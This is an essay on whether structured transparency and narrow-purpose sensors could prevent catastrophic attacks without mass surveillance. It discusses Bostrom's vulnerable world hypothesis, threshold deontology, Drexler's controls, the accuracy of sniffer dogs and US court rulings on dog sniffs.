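# Structured transparency and privacy-preserving monitoring as alternatives to overriding rights

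## The conflict between rights and preventing catastrophe

Structured transparency is a proposal for monitoring people, shipments or machines so that whoever does the monitoring learns whether one specific threat is present and nothing else. Its advocates offer it as a way to avoid a hard choice between respecting rights and preventing catastrophe. If some technology let one person or a handful of people kill millions, a government could search everybody continuously, including inside their homes, or it could respect people's rights against such searches and accept that someone would probably use the technology. Some philosophers think technical progress may make this choice unavoidable. Others doubt that it will ever arise, or that mass surveillance would help if it did.

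### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known version of this choice. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governance becomes much stronger than it is now. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or something equally bad.

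Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and it is a lucky fact about physics that both are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost. A more destructive weapon could threaten civilization even if it were harder to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization probably would not last long.

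Bostrom argues that among billions of people, some will want to cause mass destruction, whether out of hatred or revenge, as part of an extortion plot, because of delusions, or just to see what happens. He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even at great loss to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual", and he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. That would be more than eight thousand people today. They would not have to cooperate or even know of each other. If each destroyed one city, civilization could not withstand the combined damage.

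Bostrom finds that none of the milder remedies is a general solution. Secrecy fails because other people will rediscover the dangerous idea. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would be useless for something as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Stopping research altogether would end invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe in its own right. He does favour holding back particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective ones.

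Changing people's motives would reduce the danger less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, ten or a thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual removes between a twentieth and a tenth of the range. For the worst technologies, where one attacker is enough, the residual would have to shrink to zero.

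That leaves what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the capacity to intercept very reliably anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He pairs it with stronger global governance, since a single state that declined to watch its own citizens could let through an attack that kills everyone else. Whether such policing is feasible depends on how long it takes to prepare a given weapon, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from things people ought to be free to do. Bostrom also grants that narrower measures would help, such as background checks in some laboratories or having a few closely watched companies make all synthetic DNA. But these protect only against dangers that someone anticipated.

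### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance would look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways someone might use such a system.

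The cost figure that people quote from this passage is conditional. He writes that if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He adds that the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. This fits poorly with the rest of his case. By his own account, the hypothesis supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, whereas the savings come from using the same cameras for the rest of police work.

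Bostrom's Panopticon already includes privacy protections. It blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, the software sends an anonymized clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them vote that it deserves a closer look. Bostrom himself mentions structured transparency as a way to make a surveillance system harder to subvert. Privacy protections alone therefore don't distinguish structured transparency from his scheme. But in his scheme the tag still records a person's whole life, and the safeguards govern who looks at the recording afterwards.

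He also considers impositions other than surveillance. He predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, a frightened public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not recommend this.

Bostrom makes the strong conditional claim that a civilization that wanted a general ability to survive black balls of this type would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance. He does not recommend the Panopticon, though critics often attack him as if he did. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims to have found one considerable reason for stronger surveillance, which gains weight as the hypothesis becomes more probable, and he leaves it to others to weigh that reason against all the rest.

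### Rights as constraints, and the exception for catastrophe

Many philosophers think that rights are not simply one good to be weighed against others. If they were, a government could weigh the loss of privacy against the lives saved and choose the better total, and there would be no deep conflict. Robert Nozick called rights "side-constraints", meaning that they limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates the idea with a sheriff who can save ten innocent people from dying in a riot by executing one innocent person. Someone who only counts lives would say that the sheriff should do it. Someone who treats the right to life as a constraint would say that he may not, even though the rioters will then violate that same right ten times.

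On the constraint view, a government can't justify searching everybody by arguing that this minimizes rights violations, even if mass murder violates more rights, and graver ones, than mass searching does. Nearly all of the people searched are innocent, and if each of them has a right against the search, a stranger's plan to commit murder does not cancel it.

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about better results. Its hardest case is one where the stakes are very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person, and finds only two plausible replies. One is absolutism, which holds that the torture is wrong anyway. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the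 world perishes. The other is threshold deontology, which holds that rights may not be infringed for the sake of better results until the harm to be averted passes some very high threshold, after which consequences determine whether an act is right.

Many defenders of rights therefore say that rights give way when catastrophe threatens. They have good reason, since a morality that would let a billion people die to spare one person a search looks fanatical. But it is hard to say why the threshold for torturing one person should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. And if the number in danger is one short of the threshold, it seems that a rescuer could make the torture permissible by putting one more person in danger, which is absurd. On a "sliding scale" version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so a smaller danger could justify a compulsory camera than could justify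 torture. However, the state would be imposing the camera on eight billion people, and philosophers disagree about whether wrongs to separate people add up to a greater wrong.

The exact location of the threshold hardly matters for Bostrom's scenario, because anyone who accepts a threshold will presumably put it below a billion deaths. The difficulty lies in two assumptions of the torture example. Everyone in that example knows that the bomb exists, whereas a government building a Panopticon would be acting on a hypothesis about technologies that nobody has invented. The example also stipulates that only torture will work. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe philosophers who allow constraints to be overridden "especially if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe". The word "only" matters because the threshold does not justify an intrusive system if a less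 intrusive one would stop the attack just as well.

### Doubts about the premises

A reasonable objection to the idea that thousands of people are waiting for a chance to destroy a city is that hardly anyone wants to kill millions, and those who do have mostly failed. Terrorist groups usually have political aims, which leaves room for bargaining, and cults that want the world to end are small and not especially competent. Bostrom replies that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. More importantly, the past record reflects how hard such weapons have been to make, so although it is somewhat reassuring about technologies that need hundreds of willing attackers, it is little reassurance about a pathogen that needs only one.

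The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) raises a different doubt, about the technology, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. His rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under governance as weak as today's. No ordinary experiment could decide between the two hypotheses, because they concern all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap invention wiped everyone out, that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen still thinks the vulnerable world deserves to be taken seriously, because nature has surprised people in this way before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen concludes that the Panopticon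 is an extreme remedy, to consider only if the vulnerable world hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is close.

The argument is also slightly circular. Vaccines, protective equipment or better filtration might limit the harm from a biological attack without surveillance. Bostrom can answer that a technology such defences could contain would not count as a black ball. That is true, but the case for surveillance then depends on there being dangers that no defence can contain, and the urn metaphor is not evidence that any exist.

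In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor itself. He argues that technologies grow out of earlier ones, so researchers could map the possibilities in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. A rough map would surely be better than none, but it would not stop others from pursuing the dangerous technologies and might lead them there. Nielsen notes that with some weapons, knowing that an easy method exists seems to be almost enough to come up with it.

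Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Oppression radicalizes some of its victims, so more surveillance might enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to call for still more surveillance. A novel is thin evidence, and Ćirković does not measure the effect. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the argument somewhat. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much. A system that stopped nearly every attempt would more than make up for that increase, but one that missed many attempts might not.

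The danger of tyranny is harder to answer. Bostrom accepts that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently, and that people who believe they are always being recorded may stop saying anything interesting. He replies that a government that builds such a system carefully, in calm times, may forestall a worse one built hastily in a crisis, and that some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting in exchange for survival. He also thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days, so he considers building the system early and keeping it on standby. These arguments assume that stopping an attacker requires total surveillance. If it does not, much of the case for accepting the risk of tyranny fails, and so does the threshold deontologist's justification for infringing everyone's rights. It remains to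 be seen whether anyone can build a system that detects the threat while its operators learn nothing else, and whether such a system would still infringe the rights of the people it checks.

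## Structured transparency: the framework and its limits

Most arguments about surveillance assume that a government can make people safer only by learning more about them. In a 2018 talk in San Francisco, the researcher Ben Garfinkel called this the trade-off narrative, and illustrated it with a police officer and a bag that may contain a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything else inside, some of it perhaps very personal, or leave it closed and not find out about the bomb. He faces this choice only because he has no better instrument. With a sniffer dog that was never wrong, he would learn only whether there was a bomb.

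Garfinkel described a similar conflict between security and accountability. People want to know how the police choose whom to search, and whether the method is fair or accurate. The police reply that publishing the method would help people evade it. Garfinkel thought it implausible to deny that such conflicts exist, but he claimed that technology could make them less severe, and that this matters even to someone who cares about only one side. A person who places no value on privacy and would install a camera in every home still has to deal with everyone who would refuse one.

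Part of his optimism came from automation. If software examines the data first, a human needs to see only what it flags. The software can also blur faces and keep reliable logs, and testers can measure its error rate much more easily than an individual officer's. He mentioned that staff at the US National Security Agency had looked up partners and exes often enough to have a word for it, "LoveInt", and remarked that it would be strange for software to do the same. That is true, but whoever controls the software can still use it to search for an ex.

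His more surprising claim was that analysing data does not require collecting it. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know who made phone calls near all of them. Traditionally they would collect the records of every nearby cell tower, which cover tens of thousands of people, and look for names that appear at all three locations. Secure computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a result from their combined data without revealing that data to each other. With it, the police could get the one or two matching names and learn nothing about anyone else.

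### From Bostrom's suggestion to Nielsen's proposal

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed the name "structured transparency" for arranging an information flow so that only agreed parties learn agreed facts, at agreed times and for agreed uses. Bostrom took up the idea in 2019 because he worried about what he called "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a state builds a surveillance system for emergencies and someone later uses it to impose totalitarian rule. He quotes a warning that compulsory home cameras, which the police could switch on only with a warrant, would be hard to get rid of and far too powerful in the wrong hands, even if the police obeyed the law for many years.

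Bostrom suggested that such a system should run only if several independent parties gave permission, and that each decision-maker should receive only the information she legitimately needed. He wrote that, with some machine learning and "fancy cryptographic footwork", there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He left open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. In a note, he added that someone could subvert the project while carrying it out, or that flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire imitations without the same democratic safeguards.

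Nielsen went further and asked whether surveillance could enhance liberty. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would guarantee freedoms at least as good as today's while suppressing catastrophic risks. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere, because he doesn't think anyone could mathematically prove such a claim about the real world.

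Nielsen's main reason for hope is that hardly anyone has tried to design a better surveillance system. The people who build these systems have usually worked with little outside oversight, seldom divided the work among parties with different motives, and put the regime's interests before the public's. Nielsen thinks these are obvious things to improve, and he cites messaging apps such as Signal as examples of what happens when the people in charge try to put users first. He is also struck by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done, considering that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German. This is weaker evidence, because Apple can't imprison anyone and the restraint may be due more to courts and customers than to the design of the systems. Nielsen proposes a goal for research and leaves the design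 of a better system to future work.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

Letting agreed parties learn agreed facts is of little use without some idea of which facts they should learn. The framework's answer comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting. In *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity*, OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, gives the example of patients who expect to share their medical data with the doctor treating them but would object if the same data went to their employer.

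Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. A change in any of these can matter. For example, the fact that any passer-by could see the same people doesn't by itself justify a street camera, because people in the street can see the passers-by but not whoever is watching through the camera.

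Nissenbaum therefore thinks people who talk of trading privacy for security have usually mistaken privacy for stopping the flow of information. The US tax authority requires people to reveal their earnings, and on her account they give up no privacy by doing so, because that flow is appropriate. If she is right, a monitoring system could respect privacy fully rather than just limit the damage to it.

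If privacy just is appropriate flow, then an acceptable monitoring system involves no loss of privacy by definition, but people who used to argue about whether the security was worth the loss of privacy will instead argue about whether the flow is appropriate. In an early use of the theory, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) concluded that the surveillance of people in public violates a right to privacy and amounts to injustice and even tyranny.

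In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis explains how the theory applies to a new technology. The first step is to find an older setting that resembles the new one, as scholars once compared search engines with public libraries. A new flow of information that departs from the older setting's norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. Diamantis objects that this leaves so much to judgement that courts would tend to favour whichever side is richer and appears before them more often.

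He has corporations in mind, but a security agency would have much the same advantage. A program that checks everybody's purchases for signs of a weapon seems fairly normal if it is likened to airport screening but outrageous if it is likened to opening everyone's letters, and the theory doesn't determine which comparison is right. Even if the program were judged unacceptable by such a comparison, the agency could say that it might prevent a billion deaths, and few wider values would outweigh that.

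### The problems and the five components

The framework dates from 2020, and a revised version with a different list of authors followed in 2024. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) briefly restates the framework and sets out the problems that make information hard to control.

The copy problem is that once someone shares information, the recipient controls it too. A hospital that sends patient records to a research group can't technically stop the group from passing them on. The bundling problem is that useful facts come attached to other information. A barman checking whether a customer is old enough to drink has to look at her driving licence, which also gives her name and address. She can't show him only her date of birth, because on its own it wouldn't prove her age. Bluemke and colleagues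 also describe an edit problem, in which whoever holds the information may alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell.

People usually deal with these problems by bringing in a trusted third party. A tax auditor, for example, reads a company's accounts and tells the government only whether there was fraud. But the auditor learns the company's business in detail and could misuse that knowledge. The recursive oversight problem is that someone then has to oversee the auditor, someone else has to oversee that person, and so on.

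The framework has five components, which between them are meant to ease these problems:

- **Input privacy** means that someone can process data without seeing it, as in the search of the cell tower records.
- **Output privacy** means that nobody can use the result to work out further facts about the data behind it. If a small firm publishes its average salary just before and just after hiring someone, anyone who knows the number of staff can calculate what the newcomer earns. Differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured random noise to statistics, puts a strict upper limit on this kind of inference.
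- **Input verification** means that the recipient can check where the data came from, or that they have some particular property. A digital licence could prove to the barman that the customer is old enough without revealing her name or even her date of birth.
- **Output verification** means that an outsider can check that the computation ran as agreed. An auditor could then test a company's accounts for signs of fraud without reading them, and still be sure that the company had run the real test.
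- **Flow governance** is control over who may change what the system computes and who receives the result. A safe-deposit box that opens only with several people's keys is an old-fashioned version of it.

Not every case needs all five. Bluemke and colleagues note that privacy on its own can make verification harder, since a recipient who can't see the data can't easily tell whether to trust them. The digital licence is useful because it gives the barman a reliable answer while showing him less than a paper licence would.

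### An imagined system for detecting a bioweapon plot

Suppose a government wants to find anyone preparing a biological weapon, and specialists have agreed on a combination of equipment and materials that almost nobody would buy for an innocent purpose. A careful plotter would spread the purchases across several suppliers so that none of them saw the whole combination. Ordinarily, the agency investigating would demand all the suppliers' sales records and search them. Under structured transparency, the suppliers' computers would jointly search the encrypted records, and the agency would receive the identity of any customer whose purchases matched the combination.

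A scientist who buys ordinary laboratory supplies might worry that the agency will keep a file on her. Input privacy addresses this worry because the agency never gets a readable copy of the records. Her supplier might worry that officials could work out its customer list by running many slightly different searches and comparing the answers. Output privacy involves preventing this, which probably requires limiting the number of searches as well as what each one returns.

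Input verification makes records harder to falsify. If every supplier has to sign its records cryptographically, an official can't insert a purchase to frame a political opponent. But a valid signature shows which supplier made the record, not whether the customer gave her real name. Output verification guards against an agency that secretly runs a different program, such as one that looks for people who buy abortion drugs. Each match would come with cryptographic evidence that the approved program had produced it.

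None of this would stop a later government from openly approving a different program. Only flow governance addresses that risk. If any change to the search requires the consent of a court and an independent privacy regulator, the government can't make the change alone.

Even if all of this worked, the system would miss a plotter who stole the materials, and it would look only for the combination the specialists had thought of. Bostrom saw this weakness in narrow measures generally. Defining the threat more exactly means the system needs to reveal less about everyone else, but it also makes the system less useful against threats nobody expected.

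### Drexler's controls

Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) describes a more ambitious system, which could in principle notice a plot that nobody had described in advance. Drexler builds it out of several controls:

- Redaction removes names and other identifying details, which investigators can recover only with permission.
- A query budget limits how many questions investigators may ask, and query filters limit which ones.
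- Time windows can open recent data to people dealing with an active threat while keeping older records sealed. They can also delay access until the information has lost its tactical value, so that overseers can examine it later.
- Pattern discovery means that AI searches the raw data inside a secure environment and reports its findings only through filtered channels.
- Revocable permissions let overseers withdraw access after an abuse. Sensitive actions can also require several parties to agree, which cryptographers can enforce by dividing a key among them.

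Drexler notes that many institutions already use such controls. Census offices restrict the number and type of questions people can ask of their data. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors could come and what access they had.

A query budget can strongly limit mass surveillance. In a country of 60 million people, investigators allowed 10,000 case queries a year, each about one person, could reach at most one person in 6,000 annually. But 10,000 queries would be plenty for investigating every member of parliament and a great many journalists, so the budget protects the average citizen much better than it protects the people a bad government would most like to watch. The protection also depends on what counts as one query. An official who asks for the names of everyone at a demonstration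 has asked only one question, so the filters matter as much as the budget.

Drexler sketches a system against domestic threats such as hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism. AI systems inside a secure boundary have access to rich sources of information and may follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about the case. If they find substantial evidence that the threat is serious, they gain access to more information, a step Drexler compares to issuing a subpoena.

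To notice the unexpected, the AI must be allowed to examine almost everything. The query budget limits the human investigators, who in the example reach one person in 6,000, while the AI could examine the records of all 60 million. This makes the sketch uncomfortably similar to Bostrom's Panopticon, where software also watches everyone and passes on only what looks suspicious. But Drexler's investigators have much less freedom to look around than Bostrom's freedom officers, which is a real improvement.

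Still, the risk depends heavily on whether a readable copy of the raw data exists inside the boundary. If it does, anyone who breaks in or takes control gets all of it. If the AI could work on encrypted data throughout, the danger would be much smaller, but that is far harder to build than a search for names that appear on three lists. Drexler himself says that complexity, reliability and trust become harder to manage as these systems grow.

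### What the tools cannot do

The framework's developers accept that the copy problem has no solution. Once a person has read a fact, no technique can make her forget it or stop her from repeating it. The tools can only reduce how much information people share in readable form. In the bioweapon example, an official who learns the name of a customer who matched will still know it even if the customer turns out to be innocent.

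Acting on information can also reveal it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people discussed phone apps that would keep infected visitors out of places such as nursing homes. However well such an app protected its data, everyone in the queue would see who was turned away. The framework's developers describe a partial remedy, without endorsing such apps, in which 90 per cent of refusals are false and anyone refused returns to their car to run the app again in private. The rest of the queue can then infer very little from a refusal, but the app initially turns away nine healthy people for every infected one. A similar remedy would not work for the police. If officers in protective suits enter a house, the neighbours will know whom they suspect, and staging nine sham raids to hide this would be unacceptable.

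The tools also work just as well for bad purposes. A company could train an algorithm on people's online activity without seeing the data, with perfect input and output privacy, and then use the results to manipulate the same people. A government could use an encrypted search to identify everyone who had bought a banned book, and could prove that it had learned nothing else about them. The developers call the tools morally agnostic and ask for whom an information flow is supposed to be ideal, since the people who design it may not want what the people it monitors want. Requiring several parties to approve the search for the book's buyers would help only if at least one of them was willing to refuse.

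## Sensors that report one fact, and what an alarm is worth

Cryptography can limit what investigators learn from records, but many threats leave no useful records and have to be detected physically. The bomb-sniffing dog in Garfinkel's talk is a narrow-purpose sensor, meaning a device or animal that detects only one thing. An officer can't use the dog to find out what someone has been reading, so preventing that misuse doesn't depend on the officer's restraint or on a password that could be stolen.

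Garfinkel also regarded the dog as an accountable form of surveillance. The bag's owner can see that the officer used a dog and didn't rummage through her things, and since she can hear whether it barked, he can't easily lie about it. Garfinkel added that the more accurate the dog is, the less it violates privacy. That is true, but an inaccurate dog may protect very little, because after a false alarm the officer opens a harmless person's bag and sees everything in it.

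### What goes in and what comes out

A sniffer dog smells the air around a person or bag and signals a find with a trained behaviour, usually sitting down. The handler has to interpret that behaviour but can learn little else from the dog. How narrowly a dog searches depends on its training. Most dogs learn to find one class of things, such as drugs, explosives or prohibited fruit, but trainers can teach some dogs several tasks, and a bystander can't tell what a particular dog has been trained to find.

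Radiation portals are large panels on either side of a traffic lane at a border crossing or port. They count the gamma rays and neutrons coming from each vehicle and raise an alarm when the count is well above the natural background. Nearly all of these alarms have innocent causes, because cat litter, ceramic tiles and bananas are all slightly radioactive. The common plastic detectors are poor at distinguishing one radioactive substance from another, so an officer follows up with a handheld instrument that can. Missed smuggling is harder to measure because real smugglers are so rare, but highly enriched uranium gives off weak radiation that lead can block. Portals can also reveal private medical information, because people who have recently had certain scans or thyroid treatments set off the alarm and may then have to explain their illness to a border guard.

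Airport body scanners were already in use before they were limited to reporting hidden objects. The type now common in the United States bounces millimetre waves off the passenger, and at first it showed an officer in another room a fairly detailed picture of the naked body. After public protest, Congress required software that automatically looks for hidden objects and marks their position on a generic outline of a person. The machine still measures the whole body, so privacy depends on the software and on whoever controls it. The outline can also be revealing, since prostheses, colostomy bags and the bodies of some transgender passengers cause alarms. When the German police tested such scanners at Hamburg airport in 2010 and 2011, roughly half the passengers set off a false alarm. The follow-up was limited, though, because an officer who knows where the suspicious spot is can pat down only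 that spot.

Wastewater monitoring can sample a whole city's sewage. A test for one known virus copies and counts only a chosen stretch of its genetic material. Sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for, but it also reads human DNA. Geneticists at the University of Florida showed in 2023 that they could recover human DNA from river water and infer the ancestry of the people living nearby. Identifying one person from the sewage of a million would be much harder, but sampling the drain of a single house would make it easier. Laboratories can delete the human sequences before they store the results, but privacy then again depends on a rule rather than a physical limit.

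Wastewater monitoring is unusual in that its results don't implicate any individual. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in sewage from a treatment works that serves about four million Londoners. They didn't know who was carrying it, and they responded by offering a booster vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. The error rate of such a system is hard to estimate because officials can rarely find the infected people and check. Sequencing can also detect a virus among all the bacteria in sewage only once an outbreak is fairly large, so it could limit the harm from a biological attack but couldn't prevent one.

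### How often the dogs are right

Field evidence about dogs is much better, and some of the most extensive comes from New South Wales, where police take them to music festivals. According to police figures in InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023), officers there carried out more than 94,000 searches between 2013 and June 2023 after a dog had indicated drugs, and nearly 71,000 of them found no drugs, so about one alarm in four was right.

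The figures for strip searches are somewhat better. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025), an advocacy report based on police data, counts 6,716 strip searches after a dog's indication between 2014 and 2023, of which 2,713 (40 per cent) found drugs. A minister's written answer, NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), reports that officers found drugs in 217 of 355 such searches in 2024 and 132 of 213 in 2025, just over 60 per cent in both years.

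The strip search results reflect officers' judgement as well as the dogs' accuracy, because police procedure forbids officers to search anyone just because a dog has indicated drugs. They are supposed to ask questions and watch how the person behaves before deciding. The recent improvement came as strip searches became much rarer, which suggests that officers had become choosier, though better dogs or more drugs could also explain it.

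American results are similar. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants* cites a Chicago Tribune analysis of traffic stops in the city's suburbs from 2007 to 2009, which found that police turned up drugs or drug equipment in 44 per cent of the vehicles to which dogs alerted. Defenders of the dogs replied that some of the cars had probably contained drugs in the past. A dog that smells such traces has detected a real odour, but the police still search a car that no longer contains drugs. Reason also blames false alerts on poor training and on handlers who unconsciously signal to their dogs.

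The 25 per cent figure for the dogs in New South Wales is the share of alarms that were real. It depends on how many people were carrying drugs as well as on the quality of the dogs, so it doesn't show that the dogs misjudge three out of four people. Suppose 1 per cent of a crowd carry drugs, and a dog detects 90 per cent of them while falsely indicating 2 per cent of everyone else. In a crowd of 10,000, it will indicate 90 people who have drugs and 198 who don't, so only 31 per cent of its alarms will be real, even though it judges about 98 per cent of the crowd correctly. To work out the dogs' actual error rates, one would need to know how many people they passed without reacting, and how many of those had drugs.

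Still, a false alarm harms the person searched, whatever its statistical explanation. Raya Meredith was 27 and had recently given birth when a drug dog sniffed in her direction at a music festival and walked on. According to Redfern Legal Centre, police stopped her anyway, and an officer had her undress, bend over and remove her tampon. The search found nothing illegal. The police denied her account for years and conceded only shortly before the first hearing of a class action. Garfinkel's point that everyone can see what the dog did is therefore a bit optimistic, since Meredith saw what it did and for years that didn't help her.

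Even an accurate alarm may detect the wrong thing. Drug detection dogs can smell cannabis but can't tell whether its owner means to sell it. The New South Wales Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers Drug Detection Dogs* (2006) found the dogs ineffective for catching dealers, the people they were meant to catch. When searches prompted by the dogs found anything, it was mostly a very small amount of cannabis for personal use.

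### Searches that reveal only contraband

American courts have had to decide whether using a sensor that reveals only one thing counts as a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant or some particular suspicion before they search. If using the sensor isn't a search, they can generally use it on anyone without a reason.

The starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Place* (1983). Federal agents at La Guardia airport in New York suspected Raymond Place of carrying drugs, took his two suitcases to another airport and had a dog sniff them. The Court held that the sniff was not a search. It left the luggage closed, and it disclosed only whether narcotics were present. The justices knew of no other method of investigation that was so limited. But they also held that the agents had violated the Fourth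 Amendment by keeping the luggage for 90 minutes, and they reversed the conviction. (The dog had reacted clearly to one suitcase and ambiguously to the other, so its output was not a simple yes or no.)

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a cruder instrument, a thermal imager. Agents in a parked car had pointed it at Danny Kyllo's home and found that the garage roof was unusually hot, which suggested that he was growing marijuana under lamps. The imager couldn't show people or conversations, and the government argued that it had revealed no intimate details. The Court replied that in a home "all details are intimate details". It held that the government conducts a search when it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn things about a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in, and that such a search is presumptively unreasonable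 without a warrant.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the reasoning about luggage to cars. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for speeding, and while the trooper wrote a warning, a second trooper walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, which contained marijuana. The Court held, by six votes to two, that a sniff during a lawful traffic stop does not violate the Fourth Amendment if it reveals only the location of a substance that nobody has a right to possess. The Court said the thermal imager was different because heat can also reveal lawful activity, such as when someone takes a bath.

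Caballes had argued that dogs make mistakes. The majority answered that he had offered no evidence of this, and that a false alert doesn't in itself reveal anything private. Justice David Souter dissented, and called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited court cases about one dog that was right 71 per cent of the time and another that gave false alarms 7 to 38 per cent of the time. He also cited a study, which Illinois itself had relied on, in which dogs in artificial tests gave false positives 12.5 to 60 per cent of the time. According to a judgment he cited, as much as 80 per cent of US currency carries traces of drugs.

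The FindLaw commentary *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* finds this dissent odd, since a sniff reveals no other private information even when the dog is wrong. That is true of the sniff itself, but Souter's argument was about what the police do next. He contrasted the dog with a chemical test on powder the police already hold, which reveals nothing else if the powder is harmless. When a dog alerts to a closed container, the police open it and see whatever is inside, including the owner's private papers. Souter's argument seems stronger, because the police use a sniff to decide whether to open a container.

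A later case strengthened his argument. In 2013 the Court held unanimously in *Florida v. Harris* that a drug dog's alert had given an officer probable cause to search a truck, according to the ABA Journal's *Drug dog sniff outside home is search, SCOTUS says*. Together, the two decisions mean that police need no reason to use a drug dog during a traffic stop, and that the dog's alert can then justify a search of the car.

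The U.S. Supreme Court treated the home differently in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), holding five to four that police had conducted a search when they took a drug dog onto Joelis Jardines's front porch. Visitors have an implied invitation to walk up to a door and knock, but not to investigate the porch with a trained dog. The majority relied on the physical intrusion and expressly declined to decide whether the sniff had violated Jardines's privacy, so it left open whether police may use an equally narrow sensor from across the street. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues would have held that the sniff did violate his privacy, because the dog, like the thermal imager, was a specialized device for learning about the inside of a home. The four dissenters thought that people can't reasonably expect the smells of their house to go unnoticed outside.

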